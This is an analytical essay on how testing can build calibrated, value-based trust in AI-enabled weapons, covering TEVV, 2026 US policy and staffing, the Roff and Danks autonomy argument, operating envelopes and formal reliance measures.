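# Calibrated trust and the right kind of trust in AI-enabled weapons, and how testing can build both

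## What is an AI-enabled weapon, and who has to trust it?

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon system that uses machine-learned models in targeting, the steps from spotting an object to firing on it. A machine-learned model is software that draws its behaviour from patterns in example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use these models to pick out vehicles in drone video and to suggest targets to a headquarters, and some are working towards weapons that find and strike a target with no further human decision. People still decide whether to use an AI-enabled weapon in an operation and how much to leave to it. Both decisions depend on trust, and testing provides much of the evidence that can support it.

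The definition comes from *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), by Regan, a legal scholar, and Davidovic, a philosopher. They limit the term to targeting because interactions between people and machines at that stage most affect how war is conducted and whether its rules are broken. They leave out a self-driving tank, for example, because it raises different issues. The definition includes programs that only recommend targets, because a recommendation shapes what the person making the final decision believes about the scene.

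The terms "AI-enabled weapon" and "autonomous weapon" overlap but have different meanings. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some weapons that meet this definition contain no AI, as an official says in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), and much AI-enabled targeting software leaves the decision to fire with a person. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the think tank CSIS, argues that the official definition should also include the software that directs munitions, because targets are increasingly chosen there and not in the drone.

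Three examples show how varied AI-enabled weapons are. In object recognition, a model labels objects in drone images as tanks or trucks, and an operator accepts or rejects each label. This kind of automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS.

In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) count highly automated missile defence among the AI systems that the US military has long used under human supervision. The definition used here covers a missile defence system that relies on a learned model, for example to tell a missile from an aircraft, but not one that runs entirely on hand-written rules. Because an incoming missile leaves little time, the operator mostly supervises the system and rarely has the chance to judge whether to take a particular shot.

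The third example is decision support, software that gives a unit leader a picture of the battlefield and proposes what to do. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it now offers friend-or-foe identification and live video with AI analysis. The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, grew out of intelligence and targeting work. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, made it a programme of record.

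### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for several things that a tester has to distinguish. Trust is an attitude or expectation that leads a person to make themselves or their goals dependent on something else. Trustworthiness is the set of system properties that determine how much trust the system deserves for a given task in a given context. Reliance is behaviour, such as handing over a task, following a recommendation or leaving an output unchecked. The three don't always match. An operator may doubt a target recogniser but still accept every label because there is no time to check. Another may trust it but leave it switched off because the rules of the mission forbid its use.

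Konaev and colleagues warn that people who trust a capable system too little leave it unused and waste time, while those who trust a limited or untested system too much rely on it where it will fail.

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed three conditions for trustworthiness. He considers a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when used correctly, dependably avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly, and will dependably be used correctly by the people meant to work with it.

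The last condition matters most for weapons. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that requires a driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. Even if its software performed exactly as designed, the car would not be trustworthy, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in. A real case comes from medicine, where AI tools for reading medical images helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the tools raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that the physicians behaved differently when they knew they were in an experiment. If so, testing the machine alone can miss the failure, and so can testing the machine and user together in an artificial setting.

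### How a weapon goes through testing

The armed forces took the process of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) from systems engineering. Testing produces data by running the system under chosen conditions, and evaluation judges what the data mean for a decision. Verification checks whether the technology meets the user's specification, and validation checks whether a system built to that specification would serve the user's purpose.

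Suppose an army orders a model that must find nine out of ten armoured vehicles in daylight drone video. Engineers test it on a hundred labelled clips that were not used in training. It finds the vehicle in ninety-three, which completes verification. The unit that receives the model then takes it on exercise. Most of the flights are at dusk, and the model marks armoured ambulances and troop carriers with the same box. The model still meets its specification, but only validation, in this case the exercise, shows that the specification left out what the unit needed.

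Tests also differ in when they happen and who runs them. In developmental testing, engineers and contractors look for faults while the design can still change, and measure performance against the technical requirements, often one component at a time. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary service members use the whole system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses weapons for "effectiveness and suitability", roughly whether they accomplish the mission and whether a unit can use and maintain them in the field. Verification happens mostly during developmental testing and validation mostly during operational testing, though Regan and Davidovic caution that the steps are not strictly separate.

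The Pentagon's former Joint AI Center proposed a finer sequence of tests for systems with learned components. Testers examine the algorithm by itself, then the algorithm with its human user, then its integration into the larger system, and finally the complete system with real users in real scenarios.

This process has worked well for conventional equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes how aircrews came to trust their aircraft. Developmental and operational tests, followed by long use, taught them how the hardware and software could fail, what a failure looked like from the cockpit and what to do about it.

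### Why learned components strain the process

Machine learning weakens several of the conditions that made this possible. Learned systems tend to be brittle, meaning they work in the circumstances their makers prepared them for but can fail abruptly in others. Konaev and colleagues point to the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulation, but did much worse with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by crossing outside a crosswalk or walking beside a bicycle. An enemy will look for such gaps. Researchers have altered an image of a turtle, in ways invisible to the human eye, so that an algorithm mistook it for a gun.

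*Trusted Partners* judged in 2021 that this brittleness made systems based on machine learning largely unready for operational use. Armed forces have fielded such systems since, so what matters now is which conditions the tests covered. The National Academies call a data sample sound if it is a legitimate example of what the system will encounter, and a body of data complete if it covers everything the system might encounter. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because nobody can collect real data on an event that has not yet occurred, and even finding the gaps is difficult.

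Testers learn less from each failure when a system is opaque. When a conventional component breaks, an engineer can usually trace the cause and work out where else the fault will appear. With a learned model, there may be no explanation of the output that a person can follow, so a tester who sees one wrong label has little idea which other scenes will produce the same mistake. Testing can at least show how serious the problem is. Regan and Davidovic list possible responses: retraining the operators, changing the interface, adding software that explains the model's outputs or, if people still cannot judge when to rely on the algorithm, abandoning it.

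When conditions in the field drift away from the training data, developers retrain the model on new examples, and someone must evaluate and deploy the new version. This cycle repeats for as long as the model is in use. A few systems learn continuously after deployment, which makes them harder to test because they keep changing. At some point the accumulated changes amount to a new weapon that needs a full new round of TEVV, and deciding when that has happened takes judgement.

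Finally, private companies do much of the leading work in AI, and a weapon may contain several models, each with a narrow function, from different companies. That makes it difficult to assemble data sets large enough to test every AI component robustly, and better algorithms will do little to solve this problem.

### Two people with different decisions

The commander decides whether to deploy the weapon at all, typically in advance and for a whole class of situations, and can use error rates and a description of the conditions in which they hold. During the mission, the operator decides whether to hand the weapon a task or accept its output. The operator makes this decision repeatedly, sometimes within seconds, and must judge the case on the screen. An average error rate is little help in judging whether the weapon has misidentified a particular blurred shape.

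The idea that testing should build the trust of both commanders and operators can be traced to *Building Trust through Testing*, a 2020 set of proposals for adapting the Pentagon's procedures to machine learning. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote it, and the first two had held senior national security posts under President Obama. They argued that "the ultimate goal of any TEVV system should be to build trust", both for the commander responsible for deploying a system and for the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. Testers were to give both of them relevant data in a form they could easily understand. The same passage warns that TEVV must not delay the fielding of AI and requires the process to respect American values. Speed and trust were therefore both aims from the start, and they can conflict.

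Tate, who quotes the passage, objected that "build trust" treated two different needs as one. The commander needs what Tate calls assurance: enough justified confidence in the system's trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Test evidence can supply that fairly directly, if it forms part of an explicit argument. The operator needs appropriate reliance, which also depends on interface design, training and familiarity with the machine. Tate concluded that designers and testers cannot build trust into a system by themselves. The objection is a good one, because an operator who has never seen the test results, or never practised with the weapon, may misjudge it badly even if it passed every test.

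Regan and Davidovic still treated the commander and the operator as the people whose trust matters, but they set a higher standard for that trust. It should match the system's predictable performance and rest on confidence that the system will act in line with ethical values.

### US rules and test offices in late 2026

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines for reducing the likelihood and consequences of failures. It also kept an older requirement, described by Garamone, that commanders who authorise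 such weapons and the people who operate them take appropriate care and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the head of the department is now called, 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It also replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. President Trump's stated aim was faster adoption, but the memorandum still requires TEVV and calls for standardised TEVV methods within 120 days. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within law, policy and guidance, but does not list ethical values separately. The 90 days ran out in early September, and at the end of that month the government had still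 not published a new version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the *Washington Post*.

International rules are weaker still, and the United States has sided with Russia on some of them. At United Nations talks in Geneva in September 2026, diplomats from the two countries reportedly spent the last 15 hours revising the draft text. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), citing the same *Post* story, reports that they removed wording that required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Tan adds that they also removed wording on considering ethical factors and on human review of AI-identified targets before a strike, and that several provisions of the 2023 American directive resemble the deleted passages. The text was not legally binding, but it could have prepared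 the way for a treaty.

The Pentagon offices that would turn such principles into evidence are short of people. The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI has 64 efforts. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of them were incomplete as of April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

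The cuts to operational testing went deeper. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether weapons work as they should, and it oversees 173 programmes, according to Legis1. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. He projected that the changes would save $300 million a year and said they would make the forces more efficient. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing later partly recovered. The office's losses included action officers, who assess individual weapon programmes. GAO warned that the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continues.

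## What makes trust calibrated, and what makes it the right kind?

Regan and Davidovic argue that a state that fields AI-enabled weapons without rigorous testing does wrong even before any fighting starts. They draw on the just war tradition, which has for centuries dealt with when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A newer branch, *jus ante bellum* or just preparation for war, covers how a state may arm itself beforehand. They hold that a state must prepare in ways that make unjust wars, and unjust killing within wars, less likely. A badly tested weapon raises both risks, and so can a well-tested one if its users misjudge it. Testing must therefore help commanders and operators develop "the right kind of calibrated trust" in the weapon.

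Trust is calibrated when the amount people rely on a weapon is "appropriate to the system's predictable performance" in the setting where they use it. It is the right kind when they rely on the weapon because it is predictable and because they are confident it will conform to appropriate ethical values. A crew that has great faith that a weapon will conform to those values but cannot predict what it will do next meets neither condition, because both depend on predictability.

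### Where the two conditions come from

The idea of calibration comes from Jane Pinelis, who ran test and evaluation at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center in October 2021. *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) quotes her definition, which requires that service members' "operational reliance aligns with the system performance for the context". A chart in the slides for her public talk that month, *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021), pairs over-trust with misuse and under-trust with disuse. It also lists "envelope understanding" among the things testers should examine when people work with an AI system. An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which testers have shown a system to perform as expected. People who don't know where it ends can't fit their reliance to the weapon's performance, even if they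 know its average score.

The 2023 article refers to "predictable performance", whereas Pinelis referred only to performance. The difference matters if a weapon works well for a month in untested conditions and its operator relies on it heavily throughout. The operator's reliance matches the weapon's performance, but only by luck. Under the article's wording, this is not calibrated trust, because nobody could have predicted the result. That is the better standard for a commander, who has to decide in advance, based only on predictions.

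The appropriate level of trust depends on the stakes as well as on the system's accuracy. A recogniser that is right nine times in ten may deserve heavy reliance when it only prompts an operator to look at a vehicle, but very little when the next step is to fire a missile. Regan and Davidovic offer no formula for calibrating trust, though researchers have devised formal measures of calibration.

They took the other condition from the political theorist Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks, who separated trust based on predictability from trust based on values. Regan and Davidovic demand both because a weapon can cause significant harm. Their examples of the relevant values come from the rules of conduct in war, such as not targeting civilians.

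*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper for military testers, divides trust along similar lines. It distinguishes an expectation of competence from an expectation of integrity, meaning that the trustee will keep to norms, laws and ethics that fit the truster's own values. These two expectations roughly match predictability and conformity with values. The paper adds a third, benevolence, which is the expectation that the trustee supports or shares the truster's goal. Regan and Davidovic do not require benevolence, which is sensible because an operator can use a weapon responsibly without believing it has good intentions.

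Their second condition is still open to a political objection. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) criticises talk of ethical, trustworthy military systems for sidelining the question of whom armed forces use them against, and for what purpose. The objection has some force here, because a weapon that spares every civilian can serve an aggressor as well as a defender, and no test of the weapon can show which it will serve. Regan and Davidovic do address the resort to war, but mainly through the risks of escalation and arms racing. The ethical values in their definition of trust cover how the weapon fights.

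### One drone, four ways of trusting it

A hypothetical weapon shows how one of the two conditions can be met without the other. A small attack drone searches an area that its operator has chosen, marks enemy armoured vehicles on a screen and strikes the ones the operator confirms. Testers flew it over open farmland in daylight, past 1,000 armoured vehicles, 50 armoured ambulances and some wrecks and decoys. It correctly marked 950 of the armoured vehicles and wrongly marked 40 wrecks and decoys, but it marked no ambulances. So 950 of its 990 marks were correct, a hit rate of 96 per cent.

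One commander reads the full test report, including the ambulance results and the lawyers' review, and sends the drone over farmland by day. Her operator checks each mark briefly before confirming it, because one in 25 is wrong, and brings the drone home before dusk. Although the weapon is imperfect, their trust in it is calibrated and, as far as a test with 50 ambulances can show, of the right kind.

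A neighbouring unit receives only the headline figure of 96 per cent. Its operator flies in the same fields at the same hours and relies on the drone to the same degree, so his reliance fits the hit rate. But he doesn't know what the 40 mistakes were. The figure would still have been 96 per cent if all 40 had been ambulances, and the drone would then have marked 40 of the 50 ambulances it passed. He believes correctly that the drone spares protected persons (civilians, medics and wounded whom the law of war forbids anyone to attack), but he has no grounds for that belief.

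That ignorance can ruin his calibration too. Suppose the drone marked 80 per cent of ambulances and 95 per cent of armoured vehicles, and flew over a road with 20 of each after a battle. It would mark 16 ambulances and 19 armoured vehicles, so its hit rate would fall from 96 to 54 per cent. The rate was higher in the test only because ambulances were rare there. A hit rate depends on what else is in the scene, so although the two conditions are defined separately, an operator who doesn't know how a weapon treats protected persons often can't tell how well it will perform.

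Another commander knows that the drone passed its legal review and never marked an ambulance as a target. Confident in its ethics, he sends it over a town at dusk, where nobody has tested it. This is over-trust, and his ethical grounds do not cover this mission, because evidence about a weapon's ethical conduct is also limited to the conditions tested. The lawyers and testers reached their view from daylight flights over fields. At dusk the camera may not pick out the emblem on an ambulance, and in a town the drone will encounter buses and delivery vans that no tester showed it.

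The last unit has neither the report nor the review, so its crews are guessing how much to trust the drone. One crew has seen a promotional video and flies it everywhere. Another once watched it mark a wreck as a target, and now keeps it locked in its case and calls in artillery instead. If the artillery is less precise than the drone, the cautious crew's under-trust puts people living near the target at greater risk. Davidovic and Regan count the possible reduction of civilian casualties among the reasons for considering such weapons at all.

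Regan and Davidovic think that testing can produce the first commander's kind of trust, at least in part. They propose that testers build ethical considerations into the tests, and that commanders and operators receive assurance that the weapon behaves predictably and that its predictable behavior is lawful. The proposal is practical, but it departs from Roff and Danks, the source of the idea. They wanted trust that would hold where prediction fails, while the first commander's trust still depends on predictability, extended to the outcomes that matter ethically.

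### Roff and Danks's argument from autonomy

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) focused on trust because earlier discussion of autonomous weapons had concentrated on technology and policy. Their abstract starts with a kind of human trust that depends only on judgements of predictability or reliability, and so can apply to any artefact. They call this thin trust in the slides for a talk on the same problem, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Thin trust involves knowing what something will do in familiar contexts, while thick trust involves knowing why it will do it, and this knowledge carries over to new contexts. The distinction has since entered military teaching through the British military ethics card *Principles into Practice*.

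Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. A rifle has to fire when someone pulls the trigger, and it does so for purely mechanical reasons. Soldiers need more than thin trust in their comrades, because battlefield conditions change quickly and no training can cover them all. In a situation nobody rehearsed, a soldier can still anticipate what a comrade will do by knowing what the comrade believes and cares about. Davidovic and Regan quote a passage from the article that describes these as the "values, principles, beliefs and motives that guide the trustee's choices and actions".

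The weapons that worried Roff and Danks fit neither description. These machines would select and engage targets without an operator, recognise and respond to changes in context, and plan beyond an immediate goal. The slides describe them as probably near-future. Such a weapon is hard to predict because it may behave in a new way in a familiar setting or adapt to an unfamiliar one. Soldiers are also unlikely to know why it acts, because it has no human beliefs or desires and the concepts people use to explain one another may not apply to it, especially if it learns.

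The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To trust something in the changing conditions of battle, a soldier must know what it will do or why it will do it.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less a soldier can know what it will do.
3. A soldier is unlikely to know why such a weapon acts, because human reasons need not describe it.
4. So, as the slides put it, "more autonomy ⇒ less trust".

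Roff and Danks call the result paradoxical, and limit it to near-future weapons. An armed force gives a weapon autonomy so that people can supervise it less, but they can responsibly do so only if they trust it more. According to a passage of the article that Davidovic and Regan reproduce, the more a weapon learns and adapts in operationally important ways, the less its human teammates can identify and absorb its values, in inverse proportion. Nobody has measured such a proportion, so the passage is best read as meaning only that one decreases as the other increases. Roff and Danks saw no way for soldiers to develop the trust they needed under the training and procurement of the time, and proposed three changes that might make this possible.

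### Does more autonomy mean less trust?

The second step depends on what "autonomous" means. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks described the weapons at issue as systems whose functioning the person deploying them cannot entirely know or predict. If that is the definition, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, and the open question is how many real weapons meet the definition.

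Danks gave the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order doesn't know how it will move through the room, or whom it will classify as hostile. A commander might accept not knowing the robot's path, just as a driver who follows a navigation app can't foresee the turns but can be fairly sure of arriving. Not knowing whom the robot will shoot is a very different kind of ignorance. A weapon could be unpredictable in its movements but highly predictable in its choice of targets, and the second step doesn't account for that possibility. Danks came close to making this distinction when he spoke of "predictability with regard to what you intended".

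The slides also separate autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning, and the argument is much stronger for learning. A weapon that plans its own route with a fixed model is still the system that testers examined, but one that keeps updating itself in the field is not. Few systems do that, so the problem of a changing model behind the behaviour hardly arises for most weapons now in use.

These weapons can still surprise people, but for nearly the opposite reason. Roff and Danks worried about a weapon that adapts to a new context in ways its users cannot follow, whereas a brittle weapon keeps acting as if the context had not changed. Danks told Increment that AI researchers have become very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at working out which context they are in or noticing that it has changed. Either way,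 the weapon becomes hard to predict when conditions change. But the remedy may differ, since a brittle weapon needs a warning that it has entered an unfamiliar context, and insight into its values would help less.

The third step is that soldiers are unlikely to know why the weapon acts, but trust may not require them to know this. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that people can trust an AI system by having certain expectations of its behaviour, without supposing that it has intentions or morals. It adds that trust has to include the purpose for which people use the AI, as well as its performance and reliability. On this view, the values in question can belong to the people who build and command the weapon.

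Some of those values are concrete. Someone decided how confident the imagined drone's model must be before it marks a vehicle. A lower threshold finds more armoured vehicles and very likely marks more ambulances too. Setting it is a judgement about how many wrongful strikes to accept to avoid missing a tank, and an engineer can explain it to an operator in a minute. That explanation partly answers the question Danks thought users must ask, which is what the system prioritises. But an operator who knows the threshold still can't predict how the model will interpret a scene unlike anything in its training data, and Roff and Danks wanted thick trust to help in such cases.

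In Roff and Danks's conclusion, "less trust" could mean that soldiers will trust autonomous weapons less, or that they will have less reason to. The argument supports only the second reading. People often trust machines much more than they have reason to. Razin and Alexander report that over-trust is the bigger problem with AI among the general public, at least at first. If soldiers resemble the public, their trust could stay high even as more autonomy gives them less reason for it. That would be worse than the outcome Roff and Danks describe, because a soldier who distrusts a weapon at least watches it.

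Roff and Danks's argument has another weakness as a basis for Regan and Davidovic's second condition, though the condition still stands. Roff and Danks ask for values because autonomy destroys predictability, but predictability is insufficient even without autonomy, because a weapon can predictably do wrong. An anti-personnel mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be. It explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child, and nobody objects to it for being unpredictable. Regan and Davidovic's own reason, the harm a weapon can cause, covers this case and does not depend on any claim about autonomy.

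### Can a tested envelope replace deeper trust?

If new contexts cause the problem, an armed force can try to keep the weapon out of them. Testers establish the conditions in which the weapon behaves as expected, and the commander uses it only in those conditions. Thin trust is then enough, as it is for a rifle. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* supports this approach, arguing that unreliability affects how, when and where armed forces may use such weapons but does not justify blanket conclusions about them. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) compares autonomy with human rationality, which psychologists have long regarded as bounded.

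McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes that AI developers usually speak of trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, whereas lawyers usually speak of control. An envelope is a form of control, and it changes the relationship between people and the weapon by reducing what anyone has to take on trust. Danks endorsed something close to it in the Increment interview, where he called for someone who can meaningfully look at the system and its context to make a go/no-go decision before the weapon starts its mission.

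This works well in some settings, such as a warship far out at sea with a gun that fires only at objects approaching faster than any airliner or helicopter can fly. Radar measures speed directly, so the crew can check whether they are inside the envelope. Few civilians come near, and an engagement ends in seconds, so the context has little time to change. Under these conditions, knowing the weapon's values seems to add little, because whoever set the speed threshold has already made the important ethical choice.

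Land warfare rarely has such clear boundaries. The commander of the imagined drone thinks of its envelope as farmland in daylight, because that is how people describe a landscape. The model may be sensitive to something else, such as the colour of the soil or the angle of the winter sun. Davidovic and Regan point out that an object-recognition model may work very well in one region and badly in another for reasons nobody anticipated, and that it is often difficult to tell what counts as a "wrong" context. The model should be tested again in a new environment, but someone must first define what makes an environment new. The National Academies similarly note that measurements taken on a model's training data are valid for operations only if those data represent the defined conditions of deployment. If the definition omits a feature that affects the model's performance, a commander can obey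 every restriction and still use the drone outside its envelope.

The American Patriot air and missile defence system shows how this can happen even with a narrow task. It was automated but did not rely on machine learning, so it should if anything have been easier to predict than systems that do. Razin and Alexander recount its use in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged but also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three allied airmen. Testing before the war had included a few live intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that none of the tests had covered.

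In both shootdowns the operators had the time and the means to see that the track was not a missile and to stop the engagement. They didn't, because their training had taught them to trust the system when they should have questioned it. Razin and Alexander stress that many factors contributed and that the absence of any one of them would have prevented the deaths, so we can't conclude from this case that a better-defined envelope alone would have saved the aircrews. But the operators were in much the same position as the one who knew only his drone's hit rate. They could learn very little from the system's excellent record against missiles about how it would treat a friendly jet.

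Opponents also have reason to push a weapon out of its envelope without anyone noticing. Danks mentioned the finding that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a speed limit. The attacker changes what the car sees without tampering with the car itself. He expected adversaries to work hard at constructing such situations for weapons, and thought designers could realistically aim to make this not worth the effort. An envelope established by testing in passive surroundings may therefore not hold against people who are studying it.

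The reply also weakens as time passes, because a go/no-go decision concerns the context at launch. A field that was empty then may be full of refugees an hour later. Danks noted that some loitering weapons, which circle over an area before striking, can stay there for long periods without human oversight, and that there may be no way to recall a weapon once it has started its mission.

### What it costs to stay inside

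An armed force that keeps a weapon within its envelope gives up much of what it bought the weapon for. The imagined drone stays on the ground at dusk, in towns and probably in snow. If the unit comes under attack in those conditions, its commander must either do without the drone or use it where nobody knows how it will behave. Doing without it may lead to more casualties among the unit's own soldiers, or among civilians if the unit uses a cruder weapon instead. Davidovic and Regan want testers to compare a weapon with the available alternatives, including human ones, partly because a commander needs to know whether something else would work better, and an envelope shows only where the weapon works as expected.

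Testing a wider range of conditions quickly multiplies the number of tests needed. If testers wanted to cover four kinds each of light, terrain, weather, season and enemy camouflage, they would have 1,024 combinations. Showing the drone 50 ambulances in each would take 51,200 sightings and still leave out any sixth factor that nobody had thought of. Testers can run fewer tests by choosing combinations carefully, but only if results from one condition carry over to others. Pinelis said that testers could examine only a fraction of the space in which an AI system operates, and that generalising from the results was "difficult to impossible". She concluded that some failures would occur anyway and that systems should fail gracefully, which for a weapon means without causing harm or endangering the wider operation.

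The results also go out of date. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), its guide to testing AI-enabled systems, warns that configurations normally change quickly, which makes it harder for test teams and decision-makers to generalise from particular tests. An update that teaches the drone to recognise a new enemy vehicle may alter how it treats ambulances. Until someone checks, the unit can't be sure that the old envelope still applies. Freezing the software would prevent this problem, but the results could still go out of date as the enemy changes its vehicles and disguises.

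So the bounded-envelope reply succeeds for a narrower class of weapons than its supporters might hope. It is strongest when people can measure the boundary, the mission is short and the software stays the same. Under those conditions, a commander who knows what the weapon will do to protected persons as well as to targets has all the trust that Regan and Davidovic ask for, and doesn't need to know why the weapon acts as it does. The less those conditions hold, the more the commander depends on how the weapon behaves in situations that no tester has seen. Roff and Danks were right that predictability alone can't support that dependence, but they don't show that anything else yet can. Until something can, a commander with calibrated trust would rely very little on a weapon outside its envelope.

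## How can reliance be matched to a weapon's performance?

A commander who knows that a weapon works well by day and badly at dusk still has to decide when to rely on it. Engineers met this problem in cockpits, on ships and in factories long before armed forces had machine-learned models. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people depend on machines, describes people relying on automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

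### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration and resolution are two of the three properties Lee and See use to describe how well a person's trust fits a machine. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes as the machine's capability changes. Suppose a target recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time on clear days and 60 per cent in fog. If an operator's confidence barely falls in fog, his trust has poor resolution, even if it suits the recogniser's average performance.

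Specificity describes what an operator's trust applies to. Trust has functional specificity when the operator judges particular functions or modes separately instead of the whole system. For instance, an operator may trust a drone to find armoured vehicles but not to tell a wreck from a working tank. Trust has temporal specificity when it changes as the system's capability changes from one moment to the next, including changes caused by a new setting.

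Regan and Davidovic's definition of calibrated trust covers more than Lee and See's "calibration". It ties reliance to performance in the context of use, so people can meet it only if they notice that performance differs between contexts. The definition therefore also requires good resolution and specificity.

Even well-matched trust doesn't settle what a person should do, so an operator also needs some way to decide when reliance is justified.

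### When to rely on the system

A simple rule is to rely on the system in a given context if the expected loss from its errors there is lower than from the human's. Expected loss is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. For a weapon, the two main errors are a wrongful engagement, which strikes something it should not have, and a missed target.

Let W be the cost of a wrongful engagement and M the cost of a missed target. Let w and m be the system's chances of making each error in context c, and w′ and m′ the chances for an operator working without it. The rule is to rely on the system in context c when

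W·w + M·m < W·w′ + M·m′

Suppose that, out of every 100 objects, the system wrongly strikes 3 and misses 5, while the operator wrongly strikes 1 and misses 14. If all errors are equally bad, the system is better, with 8 errors against the operator's 15. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a miss, the system's weighted error total is 35 and the operator's is 24, so the operator should decide. The two totals are equal when a wrongful strike is four and a half times as bad as a miss.

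No test can supply that ratio, because it is a value judgement, like the confidence threshold of the imagined drone. It changes when the missed target is, for example, a missile heading for a barracks. The law of war also forbids some attacks whatever the ratio, so the rule applies only to choices between lawful options.

To compare an operator with the system, testers need to measure how well the operator performs without it, in the same context and under the same pressure, as carefully as they measure the system. An operator who identifies vehicles well with a minute to look may do much worse with five seconds.

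### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose now that all errors cost the same, and that a recogniser labels each object as either a target or not. It is right 95 per cent of the time in open terrain, which accounts for 80 per cent of cases, and 60 per cent of the time in towns, which account for the other 20 per cent. The operator is right 85 per cent of the time everywhere. Out of 100 cases, three policies give these numbers of correct answers:

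| Policy | Open terrain (80 cases) | Towns (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rely on the recogniser | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Always rely on it | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Rely on it only in open terrain | 76 | 17 | 93 |

Relying on the recogniser in open terrain and the operator in towns gives five more correct answers than relying on the recogniser everywhere, with no change to the software. The recogniser scores higher overall, 88 to the operator's 85, but in towns it makes eight mistakes where the operator would make three.

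The comparison of averages also depends on the mix of terrain. If towns made up 30 per cent of cases instead of 20, the recogniser's average would fall to 84.5 per cent, just below the operator's. Going by the averages, the recogniser should then never be used, although it would still be much more accurate than the operator in open terrain.

If the operator and the recogniser make mistakes independently, the same figures imply that the recogniser is right in 77 per cent of their disagreements in open terrain, and the operator is right in 79 per cent of those in towns. A conscientious operator who overrules the recogniser whenever they disagree in open terrain will therefore make the results worse. The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because a blurred image may mislead both of them.

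### Two rates that describe an operator's reliance

Testers can describe how well an operator uses advice with two reliance rates: the share of correct advice the operator accepts, and the share of wrong advice the operator rejects. An operator who accepts everything scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and one who rejects everything scores the reverse.

In the terrain example, the recogniser gives 88 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. If setting its advice aside in towns counts as rejection, an operator who relies on it only in open terrain accepts 76 of the 88 correct answers (86 per cent) and rejects 8 of the 12 wrong ones (67 per cent). He rejects 12 correct answers in towns, but this does little harm because his own judgement there is usually right. Training that makes operators more sceptical will often lead them to reject more wrong answers but accept fewer correct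 ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the values of W and M.

Both rates come from a four-way table that records whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues use such a table to calculate instead how much of the advice people followed was right and how much of the advice they declined was wrong. They prefer these measures because they take account of how often the aid is reliable. That is also a drawback when assessing the operator, because someone who accepts everything from the recogniser in the terrain example would score 88 per cent on the first measure without catching a single mistake.

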